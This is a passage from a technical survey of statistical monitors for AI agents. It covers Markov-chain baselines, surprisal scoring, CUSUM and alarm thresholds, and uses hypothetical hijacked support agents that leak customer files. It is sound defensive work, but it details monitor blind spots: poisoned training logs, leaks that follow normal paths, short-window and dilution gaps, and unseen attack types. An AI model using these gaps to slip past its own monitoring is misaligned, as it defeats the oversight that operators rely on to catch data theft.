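For *read* to *email*, the parameters are 1 and 244, and the mean is the smoothed estimate, 1/245, or about 0.4%. The chance that the true probability exceeds x is (1 − x)²⁴⁴, which equals 5% when x is about 1.2%. So there is a 95% chance that the true probability is below about 1.2%, a bound three times the estimate. The prior has little influence on this bound, since the standard calculation for zero events in 240 trials, which uses no prior, also gives 1.2%.

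The agent reads 1.2 files per session on average, so at the upper bound, a harmless email straight after a read would occur about once every 70 sessions. Two hundred sessions without one are therefore weak evidence that the step is abnormal.

The Bayesian method treats every transition as independent evidence, although steps in the same session may share a cause, such as an unusual customer. TraceToChain therefore also calculates a range by bootstrapping. It draws whole sessions at random from the log, with repeats, and recalculates the matrix each time. In its tests the two methods gave similar results, with a median 95% range about 0.11 wide for the Bayesian method and about 0.10 for the bootstrap. The widest Bayesian range, from a state with little data, was 0.34.

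### How many sessions are enough?

The number depends on what the operator needs from the baseline. The least demanding aim is to see every normal transition at least once. Suppose each of r normal transitions appears in at least a share p_min of sessions. The chance that one of them is missing from N independent sessions is at most (1 − p_min)ᴺ, which is no greater than e^(−N·p_min). The chance that any of the r transitions is missing is at most r times that. Cho and colleagues set this to be no more than δ, the acceptable risk of a gap, and obtain

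N ≥ (1/p_min) · ln(r/δ).

For SWE-agent, r = 51, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 give a requirement of 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 sessions. Real sessions are not fully independent, which raises the requirement by an estimated average of about 11%.

The bound guarantees only coverage. A transition that appears in 1% of sessions would turn up in about seven of the 693, too few to estimate its probability well. The bound also applies before Cho and colleagues delete transitions that occurred only once, so a rare transition could appear in the log but not in the final machine. The operator has to guess p_min, and if some normal transitions occur in only one session in a thousand, the requirement grows to about 6,900 sessions.

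The support agent's log contains 13 different transitions. If those were all of its normal transitions, and each appeared in at least 2.8% of sessions, then by the same formula 200 sessions would be enough to see every one at least once, with 95% confidence.

Estimating the probabilities accurately takes more data. Cho and colleagues also give a bound on the total variation distance between the estimated row and the true one, which is the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. Leaving out a small term for smoothing, the chance that this distance reaches ε is at most

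2m · exp(−8nε²/m²),

where n is the number of times the state appears in the log. To keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, the support agent's *read* row would need about 1,660 reads, or roughly 1,400 sessions. With 24 labels, the same accuracy would take about 49,000 visits to each state. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors will often be smaller, but it shows how quickly the requirement grows with the number of states.

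Wang, Wei and colleagues' monitor estimates the probability that the agent stays safe, and they calculate how much data would guarantee that this estimate is accurate. For it to be within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence, their household agent would need between 530 and 100,000 sessions with smoothing, depending on the task. In their driving tests, where the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, small errors can build up until smoothing becomes impractical. Without smoothing, between 185 and 1,016 sessions are enough, but this assumes that transitions missing from the log never happen. In both settings, they trained on only 30 sessions per task or scenario. They don't claim the guarantee for these results, which they present as a test of how useful the monitor is with limited data.

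The alternative to a formal bound is to add sessions until performance stops improving. Dhodapkar and Pishori's model predicted the next state correctly 65.6% of the time after training on 35 sessions, 72.3% after 178 and about 74% after 357. The variation between training samples shrank from 4.4 percentage points to 1.1. They conclude that around 200 sessions are enough for their matrix of five risk levels, and that a more detailed model with 60 states would gain more from extra data.

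This learning curve may not hold for other agents or tasks. It is also a poor measure of how well the model estimates rare transitions, because accuracy depends mostly on common ones. In the published matrix, the most likely next risk level is always the current one, so a model could predict most steps correctly by assuming no change, even if its probabilities for the dangerous transitions were far off. The published probabilities for those transitions are also uncertain. For example, the 13% chance of moving from MILD to VIOLATED has a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 16%, based on a training set of 2,375 transitions in total.

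### Misbehaviour in the training logs

Adding more sessions to the log doesn't improve the baseline if they include misbehaviour, because everything in the log counts as normal. Suppose the operator adds ten sessions in which a hijacked support agent read a customer's file and immediately emailed it to an outsider. The probability of going from *read* to *email* rises from 1/245 (0.4%) to 11/255 (4.3%), so the next such leak will look about ten times more likely than it would have before.

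An attack in the training data can lower the alarm threshold that Maggi and colleagues use. They take the lowest probability found in the training data, adjust it by a tolerance, and flag only what falls below the result. If the training data include an attack, the threshold before adjustment will be no higher than that attack's probability, so an identical attack will pass unless the tolerance raises the threshold. Maggi and colleagues argue that a small number of attacks does no harm because their transitions will still have probabilities close to zero. They are right about the probabilities, but their method for setting the threshold weakens the argument.

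Cho and colleagues delete transitions that occurred only once. This would remove a new transition introduced by a single attack, but not one that occurred twice, and it would also discard rare legitimate steps.

Fine-grained states can make contamination harder to notice. Maggi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks in the training data can form small argument classes of their own. The step into such a class would be rare, but the steps after it might have high probabilities because only attacks ever reached it. The effect of contamination on a state depends on the share of bad sessions among those that visit it, and this share can be large even when the log as a whole is nearly clean.

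Keeping only the sessions in which the agent completed its task would not remove every harmful session, since an agent can finish a job and still leak data. Collecting a larger log can make the problem worse. If one session in a hundred is harmful, a log of 200 sessions has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The coverage bound applies to harmful transitions too, so a log large enough to capture every normal transition that appears in 1% of sessions will probably also capture any harmful one that is equally common.

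The operator can inspect the transitions before using the baseline. The support agent has only 13 and the SWE-agent data have 51, so a person could read the whole list and look up the sessions behind anything odd. This check would reveal an email sent straight after a read, but not a leak that followed the agent's usual path of *search*, *read*, *write* and *email*.

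## Does an agent's next action depend only on its last one?

An agent's next action usually depends on more than its last one. A first-order baseline uses only the current state, but in most tests on agent logs, earlier steps add some information about the next action. How much they add depends on how the operator labels the steps.

An operator can keep more history by raising the order of the chain. With m states, a chain of order k has one row for each of the mᵏ possible contexts and m − 1 free probabilities in each row, which makes mᵏ(m − 1) in total. For 25 states:

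| Order | Rows | Free probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 600 |
| 2 | 625 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 375,000 |

The SWE-agent sessions that Cho and colleagues studied contain roughly 111,000 steps. That gives about 186 observations per free probability at order one, seven at order two, and one for every three probabilities at order three. In practice, fewer probabilities need estimating because most contexts never occur. Their machine for SWE-agent has 51 transitions, so only about 51 of the 625 two-step contexts would need a row.

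### Three tests of the order

Suppose the coding agent with the states *edit* and *test* has run its tests 100 times. It edited next 70 times and tested again 30 times, in line with its transition matrix. Splitting these cases by the action before the test gives the following counts, with the first-order prediction in brackets:

| Last two actions | Next is *edit* | Next is *test* |
|---|---|---|
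| *edit, test* | 56 (49) | 14 (21) |
| *test, test* | 14 (21) | 16 (9) |

The **chi-squared test** measures the gap between the counts and the predictions. It adds up (observed − predicted)²/predicted over the four cells:

1.00 + 2.33 + 2.33 + 5.44 = 11.1.

If the agent had a one-step memory, this sum would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so at 11.1 the test rejects the first-order chain. But the sum grows with the size of the log. A log a hundred times larger, with relative deviations a tenth as large, would also give 11.1. With a long enough log, the test will therefore reject almost any first-order chain, even if the extra memory is too slight to matter.

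The **Akaike information criterion** (AIC) penalises a model for its extra probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses it to compare orders one and two:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole log, and k is the number of free probabilities. TraceToChain, the paper's pipeline, keeps the first-order chain if ΔAIC is positive. In the example, the second-order chain raises the log-likelihood by 5.3 with one extra probability, so ΔAIC is −10.7 + 2 = −8.7, which favours the second order. With 25 states, the second-order chain has 14,400 extra probabilities, so the log-likelihood must rise by more than 14,400 for ΔAIC to favour it, or about 0.19 bits per step in a log as large as SWE-agent's.

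The paper's tests were run on artificial logs whose order was known. They accepted the first-order model for all 30 logs generated by a first-order chain. AIC rejected that model for all 15 logs from a second-order chain, but a check on the number of steps before success rejected it for none of them. A chain can thus predict how many steps sessions take to succeed and still misrepresent how those steps depend on each other. The paper leaves tests on raw logs from real benchmark agents to future work.

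**Conditional entropy** measures the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the last k are known:

Hₖ = −Σ p(c) Σ p(x|c) log₂ p(x|c),

where the first sum runs over contexts c of k states and the second over possible next states x. In the example, the uncertainty after a test is 0.88 bits given only that test and 0.80 bits given the action before it as well. If a longer context brings no further drop, the extra memory is not helping. With little data the estimate can be too low, since a context that occurs once has one recorded successor and looks perfectly predictable. Scoring the model on held-out sessions avoids this problem.

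### What the logs show

Cho and colleagues estimated conditional entropy, in bits, for three sets of logs:

| Logs | No context | Last label | Last two | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The paper concludes that an agent's previous action mostly determines its next one. The SWE-agent labels suggest a different reading. About half of them are *user:text*, the label for the message returned after each command. The agent and its environment take turns, so the label before a command is nearly always *user:text*, whatever the agent did previously. Knowing whose turn it is alone removes about one bit of uncertainty, which is most of the drop from 2.16 to 1.06 bits.

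The agent's previous command enters the context only at order two, where the entropy falls by another 0.26 bits, more than the 0.19 bits needed for AIC to favor the higher order. Order three adds another *user:text*, which carries almost no information, so the flat result between orders two and three does not show that earlier actions have no effect. In a held-out test, a logistic regression on the last seven labels reached 0.687 bits per step, against 1.071 for the first-order chain. SWE-smith has a similar pattern, with tool responses making up 47% of its labels, and the seven-label model reached 0.464 bits there, against 0.638 for the first-order chain.

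For Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing demonstrations, the estimated entropy rises from 0.74 to 0.79 with extra context. This rise must come from how the entropy was estimated, because extra context cannot increase the true entropy. Sessions average only about nine steps, so leaving out the first steps, which lack a full context, could change the estimate noticeably.

Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, found that looking back two steps instead of one gave almost no benefit in predicting an agent's next behaviour. The data came from 10,515 runs, with 87,140 steps, by four language models reviewing possible security flaws in code. The states were 29 types of behaviour. Knowing the current behaviour reduced uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits on held-out runs. Also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits.

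One reason for the contrast with SWE-agent is that Dar stores a tool's output inside the step that called the tool, so a first-order chain already takes the agent's previous action into account. Too little data may be another reason. A second-order chain over 29 states has 23,548 free probabilities, with fewer than four steps of data for each, and poor estimates could hide a real dependency. Even if the step before last adds no information, the last step still leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one, equivalent to a choice among about ten equally likely behaviours.

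Dhodapkar and Pishori found a clearer effect with their five risk levels. The chain predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time at order one, 81.6% at order two and 83.6% at order three, and a chi-squared test rejected the first-order property (p < 0.001). The average log-likelihood per step rose from −0.631 to −0.546 and then −0.494. If these averages apply to their 2,375 training transitions, the second-order chain's total log-likelihood is about 200 higher with at most 80 extra probabilities, so it would have the better AIC. They kept the first-order chain because it is faster and their monitor caught no more violations with the second-order one.

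Their risk levels probably create some of this dependence on earlier steps. The five levels compress 60 combinations of data access, tool use and reversibility, so two agents at the same level can be in different situations, which the previous level helps to distinguish. Pooling different kinds of task can have the same effect. Only 3% of their debugging sessions ended in a violation, while all of their communication sessions did, and a longer history helps to identify the kind of task.

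### Average prediction and rare leaks

All of these measures average over every step, but a leak may depend on a single step. For example, an agent might read a secret and email it forty steps later. Suppose that such emails make up one step in 10,000, and that taking the earlier read into account would make the predicted probability of each email a thousand times higher. This would improve prediction by about 10 bits on each email but by only about 0.001 bits per step on average, too little to show in entropies reported to two decimal places.

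A chain that linked the two steps directly would need an order of at least 40. With 25 states, a chain of order 40 would have about 2 × 10⁵⁷ free probabilities.

Even that chain might not raise an alarm. If the agent is equally likely to send an email whether or not it has read a secret, the email would look normal to a chain of any order. Markov order describes how the past affects the agent's next action, but the harm here depends on what the email contains.

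Better prediction also did little to help detect failed runs. When Cho and colleagues calculated their anomaly features from the last two labels instead of one, the mean AUROC fell by 0.021. Looking at a longer stretch of the run was more useful. On SWE-agent runs, a monitor's AUROC rose from 0.693 when it used only the last two transitions to 0.825 when it used the last ten. On SWE-smith the gain was smaller, from 0.540 to 0.590.

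### What a short window misses

Earlier research on system calls showed that detectors with a short memory can miss some attacks. Stide, the sequence-enumeration detector that Warrender and colleagues tested, worked well with windows of six calls, but the number came from trial and error. *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) traced the number to the attacks in the data. An attack can contain a sequence that never occurs in normal logs even though all of its shorter parts do. Stide can detect such a sequence only if its window is at least as long as the sequence.

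Suppose the normal sessions are *read, write, end* and *search, write, email*. The new session *read, write, email* contains only familiar pairs, so a detector with a window of two accepts it. A detector with a window of three flags it because the full sequence is new. A first-order chain has a window of two, so it gives this session an ordinary probability. A chain of order k has a window of k + 1 steps.

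Cho and colleagues found the same weakness in agent logs. They deleted single steps from real sessions and checked whether their machine, which stores only the latest label, still accepted the result. It accepted 39% of the altered sessions from the telecoms agent and 3% of those from SWE-agent. Some of these deletions would be harmless, such as the loss of a final step, but an agent that skipped an identity check could also pass.

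Long windows can flag harmless sessions, because those also differ from one another. In the SWE-agent data, 82% of sessions followed a path that no other session took. With a window of 41 steps, long enough to include both the secret and the email, most ordinary sessions of that length would probably contain a sequence the monitor had not seen before.

### Ways to extend the memory

If the operator can name a danger in advance, the simplest fix is to include the relevant history in the state. Adding a yes-or-no record of whether the agent has read a secret turns 25 states into 50, with at most 2,450 free probabilities. Dhodapkar and Pishori's risk levels apply this idea more broadly, since they depend on both the most powerful type of tool used so far and the most sensitive data. However, the operator must decide beforehand what to record, and each yes-or-no record doubles the number of states,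 so ten would turn 25 states into 25,600. A record that never resets also makes every later email look risky, even those unrelated to the secret.

Variable-order models use a long context where the log has enough examples and a shorter one elsewhere. In prediction by partial matching, a method from data compression, the model blends predictions from contexts of different lengths. One way to do this is to subtract a small amount from each count in the long context and give the freed probability to the shorter one. Suppose the coding agent has reached *edit, test, edit* five times, then tested four times and edited once. With 0.5 subtracted from each of the two counts, the probability of a test is

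3.5/5 + (1/5) × 0.8 = 0.86,

where 0.8 is the first-order probability of a test after an edit.

Cho and colleagues tried this method with contexts of up to five steps. The prediction error fell from 1.071 to 0.741 bits on SWE-agent, but rose from 1.243 to 1.309 on ATBench, a smaller set of safety tests. *Modeling System Calls for IDS* reports that two related methods markedly improved anomaly detection on programs. One uses entropy to choose a single window length for the data, and the other lets the length vary with the context. Variable-order models still need repeated examples of a long context before they can use it, so they are unlikely to learn a rare link between actions forty steps apart.

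A hidden Markov model can in principle bridge that gap, because a hidden state can persist for any number of steps. With 25 hidden states and 25 labels, it has about 1,200 free probabilities, far fewer than a second-order chain. But training optimizes how well the model predicts the log as a whole, so it is unlikely to produce a hidden state that tracks a rare secret. The hidden states are also hard to interpret. Training is also very slow, so *Two state based approaches to Program based Anomaly Detection* proposes a simpler method that builds a finite automaton from normal runs.

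Neural networks can use long contexts too. Cho and colleagues trained a recurrent network on up to 50 previous labels, and it reached 0.507 bits per step on SWE-agent. That result comes from a single split of the data, so the comparison with the other models is approximate. The network has about 114,000 parameters and no transition table for an operator to inspect.

Semi-Markov models address timing. In an ordinary chain, the chance of leaving a state is the same however long the agent has been there. The working agent in *Your Agent Has a Genome* followed one executing step with another 68% of the time, so a first-order chain gives a stretch of exactly n executing steps the probability

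0.68ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.32.

The average stretch is 3.1 steps, but the most likely length is always one. A semi-Markov model instead gives each state its own distribution of durations, in steps or in seconds. If a program normally writes a thousand blocks before it closes a file, the model can learn that pattern and treat a close after ten writes as unusual. This requires enough data to estimate the durations. Giving every length up to 50 steps its own probability would add 1,225 free parameters to a model with 25 states. Times in seconds also vary with network delays and server load, which are unrelated to the agent's intentions. The model still does not use what happened before the current state, so by itself it would not connect the email to the secret.

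## How is an unlikely trajectory scored, and when is an alarm raised?

A monitor uses the baseline's probabilities to give each session a score, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The unit of the score is surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of a transition's probability:

s(i→j) = −log₂ p(i→j).

A transition with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit. Adding surprisals is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, but it avoids arithmetic underflow, where a number becomes too small for the computer to store. At 1 bit per step, a product of probabilities would underflow in standard double-precision arithmetic after a little over 1,000 steps. *Anomaly Detection with HMM Gauge Likelihood Analysis* (2019) lists underflow among the reasons to keep sequences short.

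### Four scores for the same session

Take a session with n transitions whose surprisals are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. An operator can combine them in several ways:

- The total surprisal is s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, which equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the whole trajectory's probability.
- The mean surprisal is the total divided by n.
- The largest surprisal is that of the least likely transition in the session.
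- The sliding-window mean averages the latest w transitions, and the session's score is the highest average that any window reaches.

Three sessions of the support agent show how much the choice matters. In session A, the agent follows its usual path of *search, read, write, email, end*. In session B, it skips the draft and sends an email straight after reading the file: *search, read, email, end*. In session C, it needs six searches to find the right file, then reads it and ends. The smoothed transition matrix gives these scores in bits, with a window of two transitions:

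| Session | Transitions | Total | Mean | Largest | Highest window mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| B | 4 | 8.72 | 2.18 | 7.94 | 4.24 |
| C | 8 | 13.90 | 1.74 | 2.58 | 2.12 |

Most of B's total comes from the step from *read* to *email*, which has a surprisal of log₂(245) = 7.94 bits. The other three transitions add less than 0.8 bits. Session C has no step that unlikely, but each of its five repeated searches adds 2.12 bits. The total therefore ranks the harmless session C above B, while the other three scores rank B first.

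The total is misleading because it isn't corrected for length. Transitions in the operator's 200 sessions have an average surprisal of 1.02 bits, so even normal behaviour adds about a bit per step. *Anomaly Detection based on Markov Data* (2024) proposes scoring paths of different lengths by statistical depth, a measure of how central an observation is among normal ones. In its experiments, this score did about as well as conventional techniques on isolated outliers and shifts, and clearly better when the anomaly changed how the process evolved. But the test data included numerical series such as queues, and tool names have no numerical order from which to define a centre.

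An operator can also use several scores at once. Cho and colleagues gave their failure classifier the mean surprisal, the largest surprisal, the smallest transition probability, the share of highly surprising steps, and the change in surprisal between the two halves of a run. The largest surprisal and the smallest probability always rank sessions in the same order, so the classifier gains little from using both.

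### One bad step in a long session

The mean can hide a single bad step. Suppose a session contains one step of 7.94 bits among 39 ordinary steps of 0.44 bits each. Its mean surprisal is

(7.94 + 39 × 0.44) / 40 ≈ 0.63 bits.

This is below the 1.02-bit average for the operator's normal sessions, so by this measure a session containing the suspicious email looks more ordinary than a typical one.

*Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, describes this dilution as a general drawback of scoring whole sequences, because it makes brief, abrupt deviations harder to detect. *TRACER* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversations between agents and users. Tokens (words or parts of words) that serve only grammar or formatting can dominate the average, so its score filters them out. An operator could similarly leave out transitions that the surrounding software makes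 almost certain, such as the environment's reply after each command.

Averaging over a sliding window limits the dilution. In the 40-step session, a window of five transitions that includes the bad step has a mean of 1.94 bits, and a window of ten has a mean of 1.19. A shorter window preserves more of the signal, but its mean varies more in harmless sessions.

Scoring a session by its largest surprisal avoids dilution, but long sessions have more chances to produce a rare step. Suppose 1% of normal transitions exceed the threshold, independently of one another. A session with five transitions then has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm, and one with 40 has a 33% chance. The operator can set separate thresholds for short and long sessions, but each group then needs enough normal sessions to set its threshold.

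### Rare steps and unpredictable states

Add-one smoothing gives a transition that never appeared in the log a surprisal of

log₂(cᵢ + m),

where cᵢ and m are again the row's total count and its number of possible next states. An unseen transition after *read* therefore costs 7.9 bits, but in a row with only five observations it would cost log₂(10) = 3.3 bits. That is less than the 3.7 bits for ending a session straight after a search, which the agent did 20 times in the log.

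The lower score is reasonable because five observations are weak evidence that a step is abnormal. But it means that a fixed threshold can't flag every new transition, and that scores change as the log grows. If the log had 2,400 reads instead of 240, and still no email immediately after a read, the same step would score 11.2 bits.

States also differ in how predictable they are. The expected surprisal of the next transition out of state i is the state's entropy, H(i), the single-state form of the conditional entropy described earlier. For the support agent, this is 1.66 bits after *read*, which has several common successors, and 0.31 bits after *email*, which almost always leads to the end. Lee and Xiang used entropy and conditional entropy to describe how regular security logs are and to explain how well detectors perform on them. For a score, the operator can subtract the entropy of the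 current state from each surprisal:

s(i→j) − H(i).

If the chain describes the agent correctly, this difference averages zero in every state, so visiting unpredictable states no longer makes a session look suspicious by itself. The corrected totals are −2.86 bits for session A, 4.93 for B and 4.35 for C, which puts B narrowly above C even without dividing by length.

However, the correction makes poorly observed states harder to monitor. Suppose a state's row contains only five observations, all of the same next state. Smoothing makes the row look fairly unpredictable, with an entropy of 1.77 bits, so the corrected score for an unseen transition is only 3.32 − 1.77 = 1.55 bits, compared with 6.28 bits for *read* to *email*. An operator who wants to know about every new transition can list them separately, along with the number of observations in each row.

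### Sessions that look too normal

A low score can also be a sign of trouble. Suppose another agent has a state that leads back to itself with probability 0.95. Each repeat adds about 0.07 bits. If the agent gets stuck and repeats the step 100 times, the mean surprisal stays at about 0.07 bits and the total reaches 7.4 bits, which is less than the surprisal of a single email sent straight after a read. Yet the chance of 100 consecutive repeats is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

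Agents can fail by getting stuck in loops, but a high loop count doesn't always indicate failure. Cho and colleagues counted an average of 54.8 loops in failed SWE-agent runs and 25.3 in successful ones, and they describe many of the failures as cycling through familiar states. In WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs had 9.9 loops and failed runs had 6.4.

A one-sided threshold on surprisal can't detect these runs because their steps are too likely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues studied the same problem in image models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. They suggest this happens because the most probable outcomes differ from the typical ones. In the looping example, the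 most likely sequence of 100 steps is 100 repeats, but a normal stretch of that length would include about five exits.

An outcome is typical if its mean surprisal is close to the entropy H, the average surprisal that the model expects:

H − ε ≤ S/n ≤ H + ε,

where S is the total surprisal and ε sets the width of the band. If the looping state has one exit, with probability 0.05, its entropy is 0.29 bits. The stuck agent's mean of 0.07 is well below this, so a two-sided test can flag it.

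Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H as the mean surprisal of the training data, which worked much better in their early experiments than estimating it from samples drawn from the model. They set the band's width using random batches of held-out data. Their test misses anomalies whose typical surprisal lies inside the normal band. Results varied greatly between types of model, even on the same pair of data sets. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) uses a similar test with separate upper and lower thresholds.

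The lower threshold needs care when sessions are short, because their mean surprisal varies widely. Session A follows the support agent's most common path, which has a probability of about 22%, but its mean is only 0.44 bits, compared with the agent's average of 1.02. A band of 0.5 bits either side of the average would flag every session that takes this path. A low mean is stronger evidence of unusual behavior over 100 steps than over five.

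A simpler method is to limit repetition directly. One rule in Cho and colleagues' monitor fires when an agent stays in the same state for at least five consecutive steps. This suits an agent that records repeated actions one after another. But their SWE-agent machine has no transition from a state to itself, because the environment's reply separates one command from the next. For those logs, it is more useful to set a threshold on how often the run cycles back through earlier states.

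### Comparing normal and bad chains

The scores so far use only a model of normal behaviour. If the operator has examples of bad sessions, they can fit a second chain to those and ask which chain explains a new session better. With p for the normal chain's probabilities and q for the bad chain's, the log-likelihood ratio is

Λ = Σₜ log₂ [q(xₜ→xₜ₊₁) / p(xₜ→xₜ₊₁)].

This score equals the session's total surprisal under the normal chain minus its total surprisal under the bad chain. It is positive when the session is more probable under the bad chain than under the normal one.

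Suppose the operator has confirmed ten leaks, all of which followed session B's path, and fits a chain to them with add-one smoothing. A fourth session, D, is a different kind of theft, in which a hijacked agent searches once, reads twenty customer files in a row and ends. The results, in bits, are:

| Session | Total under normal chain | Total under leak chain | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 7.57 | −5.37 |
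| B | 8.72 | 1.79 | 6.93 |
| C | 13.90 | 24.34 | −10.43 |
| D | 52.31 | 79.03 | −26.72 |

The ratio separates B from C much more clearly than the normal chain alone does. Session B is about 122 times as probable under the leak chain as under the normal chain, while C's repeated searches are even less likely among the leaks than in normal use. But D has the lowest ratio of all, because the ten known leaks looked nothing like it, so an operator who relied only on the ratio would miss this theft. The normal chain alone gives D the highest total and, at 2.38 bits per transition, the highest mean.

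The likelihood ratio is appealing because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging sessions with a high ratio gives the highest possible detection rate for a given false-positive rate. The lemma assumes that the operator knows both distributions exactly and that each session comes entirely from one or the other, so it doesn't cover a new type of attack or a session that begins normally and turns bad partway through. Using a pair of first-order chains also assumes that both kinds of behaviour satisfy the Markov property.

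In practice, the operator has to estimate both chains. Cho and colleagues show that, if the other assumptions hold, the loss of detection power from estimating a state's probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that state. Bad sessions are usually scarce, so the bad chain is likely to be estimated less accurately. The two chains also need to differ. Successful and failed SWE-agent runs had very similar transition probabilities, and when Cho and colleagues used the ratio to distinguish them, it reached an AUROC of only 0.626.

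They also use this result to present surprisal under a single chain as close to optimal, but their proof concerns the difference between two chains. A single-chain score is a likelihood ratio only when the alternative is an agent that chooses every next state with equal probability, and few attackers behave like that. For the support agent, this alternative gives each step a surprisal of log₂(5) = 2.32 bits, so Λ is the total surprisal minus 2.32n.

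Ju and Vardi's detector allows for many possible impostors by using the best-fitting other user as its alternative. But the lemma no longer guarantees the best detection rate, because the alternative changes with the data.

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) applies a related comparison to the text that tools return, using a language model instead of Markov chains. The score is the text's per-token surprisal given the whole session so far, minus its per-token surprisal given only the tool's specification. For example, a booking record that has the correct format but contradicts what the user said earlier would score high, because it is surprising given the session but not given the specification alone.

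### Evidence that builds up

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard method from industrial quality control for detecting a change partway through a sequence. The monitor keeps a running score C, which starts at zero, and updates it after every transition:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ).

Here ℓₜ is the transition's log-likelihood ratio, log₂(q/p). Its average is negative when the agent follows the normal chain and positive when the agent follows the bad one. Resetting every negative sum to zero prevents a long harmless beginning from offsetting later evidence of an attack. The monitor raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h.

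An operator who has no bad chain can use ℓₜ = sₜ − k, where sₜ is the surprisal and k is an allowance somewhat above its normal average. With k = 1.5 bits, the statistic C peaks at 0 for session A, 6.44 for session B and 3.22 for session C. It also peaks at 6.44 for the diluted 40-step session, wherever the bad step occurs. It reaches 21.6 for session D because each additional read adds 1.08 bits. No single step in session D is very unlikely, so a threshold on the largest surprisal could miss it.

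The same recursion can combine evidence across sessions. Suppose normal sessions have a mean surprisal of about 1.0, but sessions from one customer's account average 1.6 after an attacker takes it over. That average is below session C's mean, so the individual sessions may not stand out. If the operator subtracts an allowance of 1.3 from each session's mean and adds the result to a running sum, the sum grows by about 0.3 per session and reaches a threshold of 6 after about 20 sessions. The operator needs a separate sum for each account, because normal sessions from other customers would otherwise keep reducing the total towards zero.

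A CUSUM that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. A higher threshold makes false alarms less frequent but delays detection. The operator can estimate how often false alarms occur by running the recursion on long sequences of normal sessions.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test also raises its false-alarm rate. In simulations of 10,000 runs reported on PyPI for *agentnorm*, an open-source library for monitoring agents, the monitor flagged 1% of runs throughout. A test at the 5% level for a rise in this rate gave a false alarm in 4.3% of simulations when applied once at the end, and in 34.9% when repeated after every run.

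The library instead uses a mixture martingale, a running likelihood ratio averaged over many possible higher rates. If the true rate hasn't risen, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it. In the simulations, it gave a false alarm 3.1% of the time. It detects a change more slowly after a long normal period, because evidence of normal behaviour accumulates. When the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the median delay was 879 runs if the change came at run 100, but 2,724 if it came at run 5,000. A CUSUM doesn't accumulate evidence of normal behaviour in this way, but it has no fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

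### Setting the threshold

The operator can set a threshold for session scores using normal sessions that were not used to build the baseline. Training sessions aren't suitable because the chain has already counted their transitions. If one of the support agent's training sessions had included an email immediately after a read, that step would have a surprisal of about 6.9 bits instead of 7.9. A threshold based on training scores would tend to be too low, and new harmless sessions would trigger alarms too often.

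Suppose the operator scores 199 held-out normal sessions and wants a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The threshold is the score in position

(199 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 198

when the scores run from smallest to largest. The monitor flags a new session only if its score is above this value, which means that it must be among the top two of all 200 sessions. If the new session is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance of this is 2/200, or 1%. Tied scores can only lower it.

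Even an inaccurate Markov chain will flag only about 1% of normal sessions, though it may detect few attacks. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new session and the held-out ones are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A change in the agent's model, tools or customers can break this condition.

The 1% figure is also an average over possible sets of held-out sessions. With a single set of 199, there is about a 9% chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 2%. A larger set reduces this uncertainty. Misbehaviour distorts the held-out sessions as it does the training logs. If the two highest scores came from undetected leaks, a repeat of the lower-scoring leak would not raise an alarm.

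A lower target false-alarm rate requires more held-out sessions, at least 99 for a 1% rate and at least 499 for 0.2%. If the operator requests a 0.2% rate with only 75 sessions, the library on PyPI uses the highest observed score as the threshold and warns that the true rate will be higher than requested. By the ranking argument, it could be as high as 1/76, or 1.3%.

Using several scores increases the number of false alarms unless the operator divides the false-alarm target among them. Five separate tests at 1% can together flag about 5% of normal sessions, so the library gives each of its five detectors only part of the overall target. An operator who combines the mean, the largest surprisal and a CUSUM under an overall target of 1% could give each score a third of a percent. Each score would then need at least 299 held-out sessions, but all three can use the same ones.

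The threshold can also be calculated from a formula. The Hoeffding test, for example, measures how far observed frequencies depart from a model. Zhang and Paschalidis (2015) found that the usual threshold formula for this test, which assumes a very large sample, is often inaccurate for small samples and so controls false alarms poorly. Their alternative, which uses the central limit theorem for Markov chains, was more accurate. Agent sessions can have just a few steps, so it is safer to set the threshold from held-out scores when enough normal sessions are available.

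### Alarms during a session

A monitor can check the score after every step, but the threshold then has to allow for the extra checks. The support agent starts with *read* instead of *search* in 10% of its sessions, and this first step scores 3.29 bits. The running mean is then already higher than session B's final mean of 2.18. A threshold set on the final means of normal sessions could therefore flag many harmless sessions at their first step.

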